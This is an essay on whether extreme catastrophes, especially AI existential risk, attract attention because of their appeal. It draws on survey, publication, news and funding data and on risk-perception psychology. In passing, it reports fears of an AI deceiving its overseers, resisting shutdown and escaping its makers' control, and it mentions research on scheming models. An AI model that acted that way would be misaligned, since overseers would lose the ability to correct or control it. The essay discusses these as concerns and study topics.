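# Why extreme catastrophes attract thinkers: existential risk, attention and apocalyptic thinking among technologists

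## The claim and its terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Over the past quarter-century, an academic field has formed to study such risks, including asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Rich people from the technology industry have funded several of its institutes. Some critics dispute the field's forecasts, while others suspect that intellectuals study the end of the world because they enjoy the subject, and that technologists, the insiders who build, fund or write about advanced technology, enjoy it most.

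The charge is roughly that clever people, who enjoy excitement as much as anyone, are drawn to the end of the world because it is exciting. A scholar or software founder who warns of extinction gets to think about cosmic questions, look serious, and take part in a story that novelists and film-makers have told for generations. Work on malaria, road deaths or biased software offers none of that. Critics conclude that the subject draws talent, money and headlines away from people who could be helped by methods we already have.

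The complaint is older than the current argument about AI. *‘End of the world vibes’* (2024) quotes the hero of Saul Bellow's 1964 novel *Herzog*, who says, "We love apocalypses too much." The psychologist Steven Pinker made the complaint at greater length in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, writing that "Doomsday is hot." He argued that commentators who spread dread look responsible, while measured ones look complacent. He added that Western storytellers have punished technological pride from Prometheus to Frankenstein, that Hollywood has made more than 250 end-of-the-world films, and that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". In 2024, a columnist in The Japan Times called talk of the end times a "wasteful distraction from addressable problems".

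Most of the debate now concerns AI. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, often with a focus on future systems more capable than today's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) groups the fears behind this research into several scenarios: people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, a system could deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI could improve AI faster than anyone can follow, until its makers lose control of the result. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as fraud, misinformation, bias and lost jobs. People who worry about future dangers have long been at odds with those who worry about present harms. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, describes "deeply divided factions", some concerned with dangers that sound like science fiction and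 others with current chatbots and fake videos.

In September 2026 the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) acknowledged the "visceral thrill" of hearing such a number, but complained that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than descriptions of AI as a useful tool. He wanted laws against fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation instead. On the same day, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "highly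 convenient" for companies that would rather not address the harms people already know about. Neither argument depends on anyone lying. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Lennard thinks guessing what the executives believe is a waste of time.

### Four claims in one

The charge combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the rest:

1. Extreme risks get more attention than ordinary problems.
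2. Their appeal, and not their importance, explains this attention.
3. Fiction and intellectual culture strengthen the pull.
4. Ordinary problems lose by it.

Ordinary problems, such as malaria and road accidents, are harms that recur or are already under way and do not threaten humanity's survival. The word "ordinary" is not meant to belittle their victims.

Whether extreme risks get more attention or less is a matter of counting, and the two sides disagree about the answer. Pinker saw a glut of doomsday scenarios. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) was surprised by how little systematic work had been done, and suspected that people avoid thinking hard about a depressing topic. Both could be right, since people can talk a great deal about a subject they rarely study.

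The claim about appeal is a claim about causes, so counting how much effort each problem attracts can't establish it alone. Even if extinction turned out to attract more effort than malaria, the reason might be that people think it matters more. They might also think so and enjoy the subject, as a surgeon can enjoy surgery. A critic therefore has to find a case where appeal and importance predict different results, such as two equally serious dangers where the more dramatic one attracts more researchers.

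Critics can suggest a plausible motive for this attraction. In *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer observes that prophets of AI doom and of AI utopia both promise an end to "the ordinary grinding work of life", and he thinks many people want that end even if it comes through doom. But in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026), the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues that catastrophes often become harder to imagine as they grow. Nobody could photograph the extinction of humanity the way they could a ruined city, for example. If Mudd is right, extinction should not be very gripping, and critics need to explain which part of it attracts people.

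Stories could strengthen the appeal of catastrophe in at least two ways. They could make people want to think about it, or make certain catastrophes seem more likely than they are. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball accuses the AI industry of exploiting a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines. Intellectual culture is a separate influence. Pinker's remark about looking responsible belongs here, because a writer can gain a reputation for seriousness without being influenced by disaster stories. The appeal might exist without either influence, since people may well have found catastrophe absorbing before there were novels about it.

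Whether work on extreme catastrophes takes money and attention away from ordinary problems depends on what people would otherwise have done. A philanthropist who stops funding asteroid defence may fund malaria nets instead, or may spend the money on personal luxuries. The AI version of this claim, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. This could be true even if nobody working on extinction found the subject exciting, because the work would still take up their time, so proving the hypothesis would not show that excitement draws people to the subject.

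A critic could also win all four points and leave the main question open. None of them settles whether a given catastrophe will happen.

### Existential risk, global catastrophe, ordinary problem

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the term "existential risk". He defined it as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached the definition by sorting risks along two dimensions. Scope is the number of people a risk affects, and intensity is how badly it affects each of them. An endurable harm is one from which the victims can recover, or with which they can cope; a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom's own examples fill the grid:

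| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom uses "endurable" as a technical term, though a harsh one. He applies it to a conventional world war and to a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

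Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, separate from the other two. The term "existential risk" describes how bad an event would be and leaves open how likely it is. At the time of the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the best estimate they have. A sceptic can therefore accept his definition but argue that the probabilities are tiny or unknowable, as Pinker largely does.

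"Global catastrophe" is a wider and vaguer term. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, notes that it has no single precise definition. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage; another is the death of 10% of humanity. The US Congress, in the statute reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, restricted "existential risk" to human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that would significantly set back civilisation worldwide. The funder Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, used "global catastrophic risk" for outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. A count of search results for these phrases will therefore mix several different subjects.

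Three cases show where the borders are awkward.

A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people today, which is a global catastrophe on either threshold. It would be at least twice as deadly, in proportion, as the influenza of 1918, which according to HuffPost killed as many as one person in twenty. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six. Humanity recovered from all of them, so even a pandemic this large would not be existential unless it set off a further collapse that proved permanent. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could by itself cause extinction. Bostrom calls even the worst such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Many readers will recoil from that phrase, and the charge is partly about that reaction.

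The second case is a gradual loss of human control over institutions. deBoer fears something of this kind more than he fears killer robots. He points out that software already picks what people watch, and says it may next pick what they buy, and then perhaps take over government, bureaucracy and education, with everyone's apathetic consent. This need not kill anyone, so it is not an existential risk under the American statute. It could be one under Bostrom's definition if the loss were permanent and drastic. Only one of his four classes of existential disaster, which he calls "bangs", involves sudden extinction. In the others, human life goes on but humanity never reaches its potential, or reaches only a narrow and undesirable part of it, or builds an advanced civilisation that slowly loses what people value. (He measures potential partly by whether humanity can develop into "posthumanity",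 a successor society shaped by radically new technology, and someone who does not want that will find this half of the definition less alarming.) In its early stages, the same process is an ordinary problem about recommendation software. It is a useful test of the charge because it may be existential without being dramatic.

Climate change can be classed as both an existential risk and an ordinary problem. It is already under way and doing damage, which makes it an ordinary problem by definition, if not by size. Bostrom listed moderate warming as endurable and runaway warming as a possible cause of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two leading writers on existential risk, judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". How a critic classifies climate change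 can decide the argument in advance. Pinker names climate change and nuclear war as the genuine threats that lose urgency when people lump them together with exotic ones, although nuclear war has been on the existential-risk list from the beginning. He is distinguishing well-established dangers from speculative ones, rather than existential risks from ordinary problems.

### Apocalypse and extinction

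The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that "apocalypse" and "extinction", which critics tend to use interchangeably, are nearly opposites. People have prophesied the end of the world for as long as they have told stories, but in the old stories the end always carries a moral or a revelation. An apocalypse in this sense completes history and shows its purpose. Gods or souls survive it, or creation begins again. Plato described cataclysms that wiped out earlier humanities as part of an eternal cycle. Lucretius thought that our world would die and that another would eventually replace it.

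After extinction, the physical universe carries on with nobody left for whom anything could matter, and nothing has been completed. Moynihan thinks people could not properly conceive of this until a few centuries ago, because they assumed that whatever nature lost would return. He cites the Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth perished, the human species would vanish for good, and he credits Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) with the first proper depiction of a world whose plants and animals outlive humanity.

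The distinction matters to the charge because much of the supposed attraction depends on the catastrophe having a meaning. Pinker quotes the writer Eric Zencey, who sees a "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because the actions of anyone living in the Last Days take on historic significance. Extinction as Moynihan describes it would leave no one to witness those actions. Estimating the odds of an asteroid strike is quite unlike prophecy, and a critic who calls such work apocalyptic must show that the researcher also expects a final transformation that gives history its purpose. AI is harder to classify because the same people often forecast both ruin and paradise. Lennard hears "theological overtones" in the story that humanity is nearing a threshold with destruction or salvation on the other side.

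Moynihan has held a fellowship at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not a neutral party. He also distinguishes between ideas that people do not always keep separate. Someone can hold the modern concept of extinction and still get from it the old satisfaction of living at the climax of history.

### What counts as attention

A group's attention to a subject consists of worry, news coverage, scholarly papers, money from donors and governments, and the careers some members make of it. Pinker combines nearly all of these in the phrase "resources, brainpower and anxiety", but each can rise or fall separately, and at very different speeds.

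In September 2026, for example, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, though prominent AI researchers had been stating their odds of catastrophe for years, according to Axios. Coverage and public worry jumped within days. The number of papers and careers devoted to the subject could not have changed much that week, because papers take months to write and careers take years to build. A critic who looked only at headlines would have found a society obsessed with extinction, even though hardly anyone may have been employed to work on it.

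The charge is mainly about the attention of intellectuals and technologists. A few thousand of them could talk about little besides extreme catastrophes while health ministries carried on as before.

Finally, the kinds of attention differ in how scarce they are. The length of a career is nearly fixed, so an epidemiologist who spends ten years on engineered pandemics does not spend those years on malaria. Space on a front page is also limited. Money is less clearly scarce, because a donor moved by extinction might otherwise have given nothing. Worry is the least clear case. Axios notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. Someone newly frightened of superhuman machines may also object more strongly to the data centre down the road.

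## How much attention extreme risks receive

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) charted the number of scholarly papers on several subjects, using a 2012 search of the academic database Scopus. It showed many more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. People who think scholars neglect extinction still repeat the comparison because it contradicts the claim that extreme risks get more attention than ordinary problems.

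Searching for papers that mention "human extinction" is a weak way to measure attention to extreme risks, because it finds people who discuss extinction as a subject and misses many who study things that might cause it. A physicist who models the smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war doesn't need to use the phrase, whereas almost any paper about dung beetles will contain the words "dung beetle". The search is also old, and most of the field's growth came later.

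### Counting papers

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made a more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. Many were not about global catastrophes, because "existential risk" can also describe the threat an illness poses to a patient or a new competitor poses to an industry. The team grouped documents that cited the same references, discarded the irrelevant groups, and kept 1,105 documents for its review.

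The field produced about 10 publications in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, with climate change close behind. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. Judging by first names, about 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. A small group wrote most of the founding texts and most of the research on feeding people after a global disaster. A field this small and uniform could easily follow the tastes of a few people, which makes the critics' suspicion about motives somewhat plausible, but these figures don't show what those tastes are.

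Nuclear war does not form a group of its own in the count, and asteroids and ecosystem collapse barely appear. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers on nuclear war and ecosystems never adopted the newer terms because their fields were already established when those terms were coined. The count also misses much technical work on AI safety, which appears on internet forums that OpenAlex does not index. The 150 papers a year therefore come mostly from people who use a particular label, and the total amount of work on extreme catastrophes must be several times larger.

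Even several times 150 papers would be few. Scholars publish roughly three million papers a year, and PubMed, the main index of medical research, adds around 5,000 a year on malaria alone. Critics can correctly cite fifteenfold growth in thirteen years, but defenders are also right that the total is small.

AI is the field where extreme risks are most likely to receive too much attention. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share of accepted papers in this category rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (about a thousand).

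That 8.3% includes many papers that are not about catastrophe. The largest category, with 657 papers, is interpretability, or working out what goes on inside a model. Next are training models to behave as intended (457), making them resist inputs designed to fool them (298), and attacking them to find their weaknesses (286). A bank that wants its chatbot to keep account details private needs much of the same research. Six small categories are more closely related to catastrophe, including tests for dangerous abilities, models that scheme or deceive, and biological risk. Together they hold 114 papers, about 5% of the safety papers and 0.2% of the whole collection.

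That 0.2% probably understates how many researchers are motivated by fear of extinction, since an interpretability researcher may have that fear and see no reason to mention it in an abstract. However, the group checked 954 of the 2026 safety papers for links to known safety organisations or their funders and found them in only 150. Most of the recent growth comes from researchers outside the community that works professionally on extinction risk.

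### What AI researchers worry about

Papers show what researchers work on, but finding out what worries them requires asking them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey so far. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to a public repository and got 4,260 usable responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

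Only 3.4% of the researchers' answers, from about 126 people, were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). More researchers worried about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices.

The 3% figure is low partly because the categories are narrow. There are separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), which is the worry that people will fail to keep AI in line with human values or under human direction, and for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer filed under safety was that artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, is approaching "but we are not ready". Adding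 these four categories to the 3% would give as much as 12%, which is more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer can count in several categories. A fair comparison would also merge malicious use with misuse, which would put that pair well ahead again. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

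A second large survey seems to contradict the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on a third. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

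Both results can be true, because the two teams asked different questions. Suppose a researcher is nearly certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos and also sees a 5% chance that it will end humanity. She can honestly name fake videos as her greatest worry and still put the probability of extinction at 5%. If every researcher were like her, one survey would find that nobody worries most about extinction and the other would find a median estimate of 5%. Grace and colleagues' respondents come close to this. When asked how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the harms.

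The survey's medians are poor evidence of how likely AI is to cause extinction, though they are good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The answers are also inconsistent. The median was 5% for extinction from AI in general but 10% for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but researchers with well-formed estimates would not produce this pattern as a group.

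The people who ran the surveys also disagree about whose sample is better. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the 5% survey, says that 15% of the researchers her team contacted took part, against 4% for the London survey. The London team reports 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started its questionnaire, while the 4,260 usable responses come to about 4%. A low response rate matters most if people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions on it. Grace's team didn't mention extinction in its invitation, and it found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts for the subject therefore don't explain the result, although people who have barely considered a question are not the best judges of it.

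Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has long been interested in existential risk, and the London group concludes that researchers and policymakers should work on known harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

The wording of a question can also lead people to rank extreme risks higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts picked, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities drew 21.6%, about the same as disinformation. A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of, and having three choices lets them include an unlikely disaster as well as a more likely but lesser harm. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)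 cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a survey a year later in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

Opinion may also have shifted since the London team did its fieldwork more than two years ago. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That is a much stronger position than giving extinction a 5% chance, though researchers could hold it because they worry about jobs or security.

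### News and money

The critics' best evidence that drama attracts attention comes from news coverage. In *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie and colleagues at the research site Our World in Data compared how many Americans died from each of fifteen causes in 2023 with how many articles the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News published about each cause. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed very few Americans that year, and its share of the coverage was thousands of times its share of the deaths.

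Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since news should cover what is new, and a newspaper that covered heart attacks in proportion to the deaths they cause would have little room for anything else. The fifteen causes of death did not include extinction. The coverage that heart disease lost went mostly to murders and terrorist attacks, which threaten a few people at a time and have identifiable victims and culprits. The comparison shows that editors favour dramatic deaths over common ones, but not that they favour the largest possible catastrophe.

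Donors spend far more on ordinary problems than on extreme risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated that the world spent around 100 million dollars a year on work specifically meant to reduce existential risk, and remarked that people spend more on ice cream. The Gates Foundation alone set a budget of 9 billion dollars for 2026, most of it for health and development in poor countries. Governments and charities gave about 39 billion dollars for health in such countries in 2025, down about a fifth from the year before, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation.

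AI has brought a lot of money into the field since Ord made his estimate. But even if the total had grown tenfold, to a billion dollars, it would still be about a ninth of one foundation's budget and less than 3% of international health aid. Ord's definition also leaves out most spending on vaccines, arms control and clean energy, some of which may do more to prevent a global catastrophe than the work he counts.

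Money for extreme risks doesn't simply go to the most spectacular ones. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, was cutting its programmes in 2025 while funders turned towards AI. A sky dark with soot is surely as gripping as an AI that its makers can't control, so excitement alone doesn't explain the donors' preference, although fashion might.

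### Too much compared with what?

Whether any of these amounts is excessive depends on the denominator, meaning the quantity that someone divides the attention by.

One way to judge how much attention a danger deserves is by the number of people it has already killed, which is the comparison Our World in Data made. Human extinction has killed nobody, so by this measure it deserves no research. Neither would a new virus until it had killed someone, so the measure can't be right for dangers that people hope to prevent.

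Attention can also be measured as a share of a group's total effort. Extreme risks get a very small share from scholars, with about 150 labelled papers out of three million, and a small share from donors. Their share among machine-learning researchers is modest and growing fast if all of AI safety counts, but tiny if only the papers closest to catastrophe do. A small share doesn't prove neglect, however, because most subjects get a small share.

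A third choice is expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year and gets around 5,000 papers, or one for every 120 deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If its probability is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is 800,000 lives a year, and the 150 papers on catastrophic risk come to one for every 5,300 expected deaths, so scholars would be badly neglecting extinction compared with malaria. If the probability is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives a year and there is one paper for every 53 expected deaths, more than twice malaria's rate. The two rates are equal at a yearly probability of roughly 1 in 450,000.

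This arithmetic is crude because it ignores future generations, treats every paper as equally useful, and leaves out relevant research that doesn't use the field's label. Still, it shows that a critic who says scholars as a whole give extinction too much attention must either think extinction is very unlikely or have some reason for not multiplying probabilities by lives at all.

Extreme risks clearly get more than an even share of attention inside the community built to study them, and in the news after an event like Coxon's resignation. But the charge is aimed mostly at technologists, who are the hardest group to count. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the American government support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Google alone employs well over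 100,000 people, so the signatories are about 1% or less of the industry's staff. However, most of the staff sell advertising, maintain data centres or do other work far from the most advanced models, and the share could be large among the few thousand who build them. Even a large share would only show how many fear losing control of AI, since the statement does not mention extinction.

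## Why catastrophe grips people and extinction often does not

The Our World in Data comparison showed that American news outlets give murder and terrorism far more space than heart disease. Psychologists have studied preferences like this since the 1970s, and much of their work supports the critics, because it shows that people pay attention to dramatic dangers out of proportion to the harm they cause. Yet some of the same research suggests that people should find it hard to keep their attention on human extinction.

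### What draws people to catastrophe

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, on nine scales. One scale ran from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill many at once, and another from risks people can think about calmly to risks they dread at gut level. Hazards that scored high on one scale usually scored high on certain others, and two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the pattern.

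The first dimension is dread. In Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a hazard scores high on dread if people can't control it, it kills many at once, it is usually fatal, and those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which Slovic calls "unknown risk". It covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to take effect, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well.

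In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online and found almost the same ranking of risks, although dread counted for more. Participants who judged the risk of dying gave nuclear power an average score of 64, smoking 56 and motor vehicles 50. Yet smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year, while the country's nuclear power stations kill hardly anyone.

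Larger studies support dread more strongly than unfamiliarity as a dimension of risk perception. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, and dread was again the main dimension. The second dimension explained barely more of the variation than the third or fourth, and newness was tied at least as closely to dread as to any separate dimension. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found both dread and unfamiliarity in the pooled answers of 382 people, but only modest support for the two dimensions in any one person's answers.

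Dread explains why people fear some hazards more than the death toll warrants, but it doesn't show that they like thinking about those hazards. Someone who dreads nuclear power may just want it shut down.

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, reviews the evidence in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). In a 1978 experiment, people guessed that accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought murder was a more common cause of death than diabetes. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely tracked the papers' coverage. The news therefore distorts people's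 sense of danger, which presumably makes them more willing to read similar stories.

The best experimental evidence on what people choose to read comes from Upworthy, a website that promoted itself as a source of positive news. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random, and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on 22,743 of these experiments and analyzes the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

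The effect is real but small. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so an extra negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three more readers for every 10,000 people. An editor with millions of visitors would still want those readers. But the headlines in each experiment advertised the same story, so the experiments tested the effect of wording, not whether readers prefer stories about disasters to other stories.

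The results for particular emotions fit poorly with the critics' argument. Sad words increased clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is more public than reading. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that people do share negative articles more. A frightening forecast might therefore spread widely among people who had little interest in reading it themselves.

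Morbid curiosity, the wish to find out about dangerous or gruesome things, comes closest to the enjoyment that critics have in mind. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, and true-crime podcasts have millions of listeners. A common explanation is that people can learn about threats this way without being exposed to them. In 2021 the psychologist Coltan Scrivner published a questionnaire that measures the trait, with questions about violence, injured bodies, the minds of dangerous people and paranormal threats. Morbid curiosity may explain the audience for disaster films better than it explains research on extinction, since a film about the end of the world can include all of these things and a paper estimating the yearly probability of extinction includes none of them.

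### What turns people away from extinction

Availability makes extinction seem less likely, because nobody can remember one. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study which found that people who managed land on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees made this worse by stopping the small floods that had kept people cautious. People took fewer precautions, and although floods became rarer, each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss went up. Similarly, someone who lived through Covid-19 may assume it was about as bad as a pandemic can get.

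Recent surveys don't support Yudkowsky's conclusion that people probably underestimate the risk of extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely humanity was to die out within a century. The median answer was 5%, compared with 6% in a survey of 80 specialists. Chinese participants gave a median of 15%. The answers depend heavily on the question, though. When an earlier study asked people how long humanity had left, only about 3% of respondents said a century or less.

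Scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, is a more serious obstacle. In the standard experiment, which Yudkowsky describes, researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

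The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide what to pay based on that image. Each group heard only one of the three numbers, and people might have been more consistent if they had seen them all. But another study found a similar pattern with human lives. A 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water raised what people would pay to remove it about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If feelings grow this slowly, the extinction of 8 billion people will seem far less than a thousand times worse than a disaster that kills 8 million.

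People may also avoid extinction because it reminds them that they will die. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message or clinging harder to what they already believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use the theory to explain why warnings of extinction from AI have not started a mass movement, but acknowledge that they are extending it from other subjects and have not tested it on this one. The theory itself is also in some doubt, because Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments, found no effect. Nor does every reminder of death drive people away, since stories about murder sell newspapers. Perhaps people like reading about other people's deaths but avoid thinking about their own, and extinction, unlike most news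 stories, would include the reader's death.

### How people judge extinction when asked

Most people agree that extinction would be bad. What they tend not to see is why it would be much worse than a catastrophe that a few people survived. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to consider three outcomes:

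- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

Most people, 83% in a British sample and 88% in an American one, ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as the next best, and everyone dying as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked those people which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. Anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first gap, which involves four times as many deaths. To choose the second, a person has to care about what is lost when nobody remains to recover. The researchers describe people who choose it as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

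Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans who got this question chose the second gap. Other participants read the same three outcomes, plus a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. Of these, 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States chose the second gap. Among participants told that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, the shares were 77% and 67%.

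When Schubert and colleagues asked about zebras, with no reminder, 44% of the British participants thought that losing the last fifth was worse than losing the first four-fifths, nearly twice the share who said the same of humans. The researchers infer that people who imagine a human catastrophe are so occupied with its victims that they don't consider the loss of the species, which fits the results. The responses given after the reminder are weaker evidence, because a paragraph about humanity's lost future strongly hints at which answer the researchers find interesting. Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not choose that answer.

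Coleman and colleagues found that extinction also ranks low when people compare it with other issues. Of the Americans they asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. Another group ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But the rankings of extinction varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

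Thinking extinction unlikely does not fully explain why people rank it low. Americans said the chance would have to be about 30% this century before it became the top priority, six times their own estimate. In another experiment, the researchers first asked people what chance of losing a city of a million would justify making that the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people ranked extinction no higher against other issues. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by stakes also failed to change people's priorities. People seem to decide how much extinction matters without this calculation, which advocates of reducing the risk recommend.

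Campaigners have run into the same difficulty. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw the messages in sets of four and chose which in each set would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

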